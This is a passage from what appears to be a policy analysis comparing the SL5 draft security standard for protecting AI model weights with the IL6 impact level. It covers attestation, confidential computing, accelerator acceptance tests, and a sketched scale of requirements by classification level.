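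For the SL5 memory entry, the draft requires that data arrive at the accelerator encrypted and that the accelerator encrypt it again before the host can reach it. The draft does not require encryption of the accelerator's own memory, where it relies on isolation and tamper protection.

On releasing model weights, Thiergart and colleagues explain that attestation lets the sender check an accelerator before sending it sensitive data. They do not set out a rule requiring a key service to withhold the key when the check fails.

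None of the three deals with an offline verifier. This is a notable gap in the SL5 draft, which requires both an air gap and remote attestation but does not say how often someone should carry in fresh verification data or what should happen when a delivery is late.

The supply-chain row shows the clearest difference in detail. Guo and Tomlinson describe the threat but leave the remedy to another project. The SL5 draft requires buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Buyers must confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical components, for example with X-rays. An agency could adopt these acceptance tests soon, even if it does not plan to require attestation every time a server starts.

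### Why impact levels do not convert into security levels

An impact level such as IL6 describes the information in a system and the harm that would follow from losing it, while a security level such as SL5 describes the attacker the system can probably stop. IL6 is therefore not a version of SL5, even though each is the top of its scale.

Suppose an AI company has trained the world's most capable model. The weights are not classified, so no rule would require the company to keep them at IL6, but a foreign government might spend $1 billion to steal them. The company would need something like SL5. A Secret server holding routine supply schedules has to be at IL6 even if no foreign intelligence service makes it a priority, and its owner might reasonably prepare for a weaker attacker.

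The two scales also measure success differently. DISA authorizes a service at IL6 after assessing it against a list of controls. A service can meet every control and still be breached by a sufficiently capable attacker, and the published IL6 rules contain no claim to the contrary. An SL5 label would mean that such an attacker would probably fail, which is much harder to demonstrate. No government body certifies systems at RAND's levels, and under the SL5 draft a company's own security chief would approve its facilities.

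Thiergart and colleagues intend the complete SL5 standard to build on IL6, and they plan to include a detailed mapping between the two in a later version. SL5 would then start from the IL6 controls and add further requirements. This would not mean that an existing IL6 cloud had reached any particular security level.

The Action Plan called for data centers that would both hold the most sensitive data and resist attacks by the most capable states. An authorizing official who wants to follow it has to judge, for each system, how much harm a loss would do and who is likely to try to cause one.

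### How requirements could rise with classification

The following sketch is an inference from these proposals and from the strengths and weaknesses of current hardware. No public document sets out such a scale, and the classified rules may already differ from it. Each row adds to the one above.

| Type of work | What an agency might add | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Attested boot, keys released only to machines on the agency's own list, and a verifier inside the network | Many servers already have the hardware, and the model runs at nearly full speed |
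| Top Secret | Confidential computing on the CPU and GPUs, a hash of the weights in the evidence, and acceptance tests for accelerators | A loss would do more harm, and the most capable attackers are more likely to try |
| Compartmented | Separate keys and approved lists for each compartment, and no sharing of GPUs between compartments | A cleared administrator may not have permission to see the compartment's data |
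| Special access | Tamper protection, closer inspection of parts, and a limit on outgoing data, chosen program by program | A few programs may justify preparing for an attacker at SL5 |

The argument for confidential computing changes most in compartmented systems. At Top Secret, an agency can say that its administrators are cleared to see anything on the server, even if they have no need to. In a compartmented system, some administrators may hold the right clearance but not be admitted to the compartment. The agency then has to admit more people, hire administrators for each compartment, or stop the administrators from reading the server's memory. Confidential computing is a way to do the last of these, and it could save money if it let one team run servers for several compartments.

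The order is not strict. A special access program can hold Secret information, and its managers might reasonably skip some of the measures in the middle rows if the program has its own servers and a few trusted staff. The agency would also have to phase in the hardest requirements, since accelerators that meet the SL5 draft may not be available before 2028 or 2029.

NSPM-12 ordered a report on classified clouds for civilian agencies, and that report may already contain an official version of part of this scale. The White House told the report's drafters to coordinate it with NSPM-11's roadmap for high-security AI facilities, so the report is a natural place for AI hardware requirements.

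A server's need for tamper protection could depend as much on its location as on its classification. A Secret server in a vehicle may need it more than a Top Secret server in a guarded building, even though Secret work comes first in the table.
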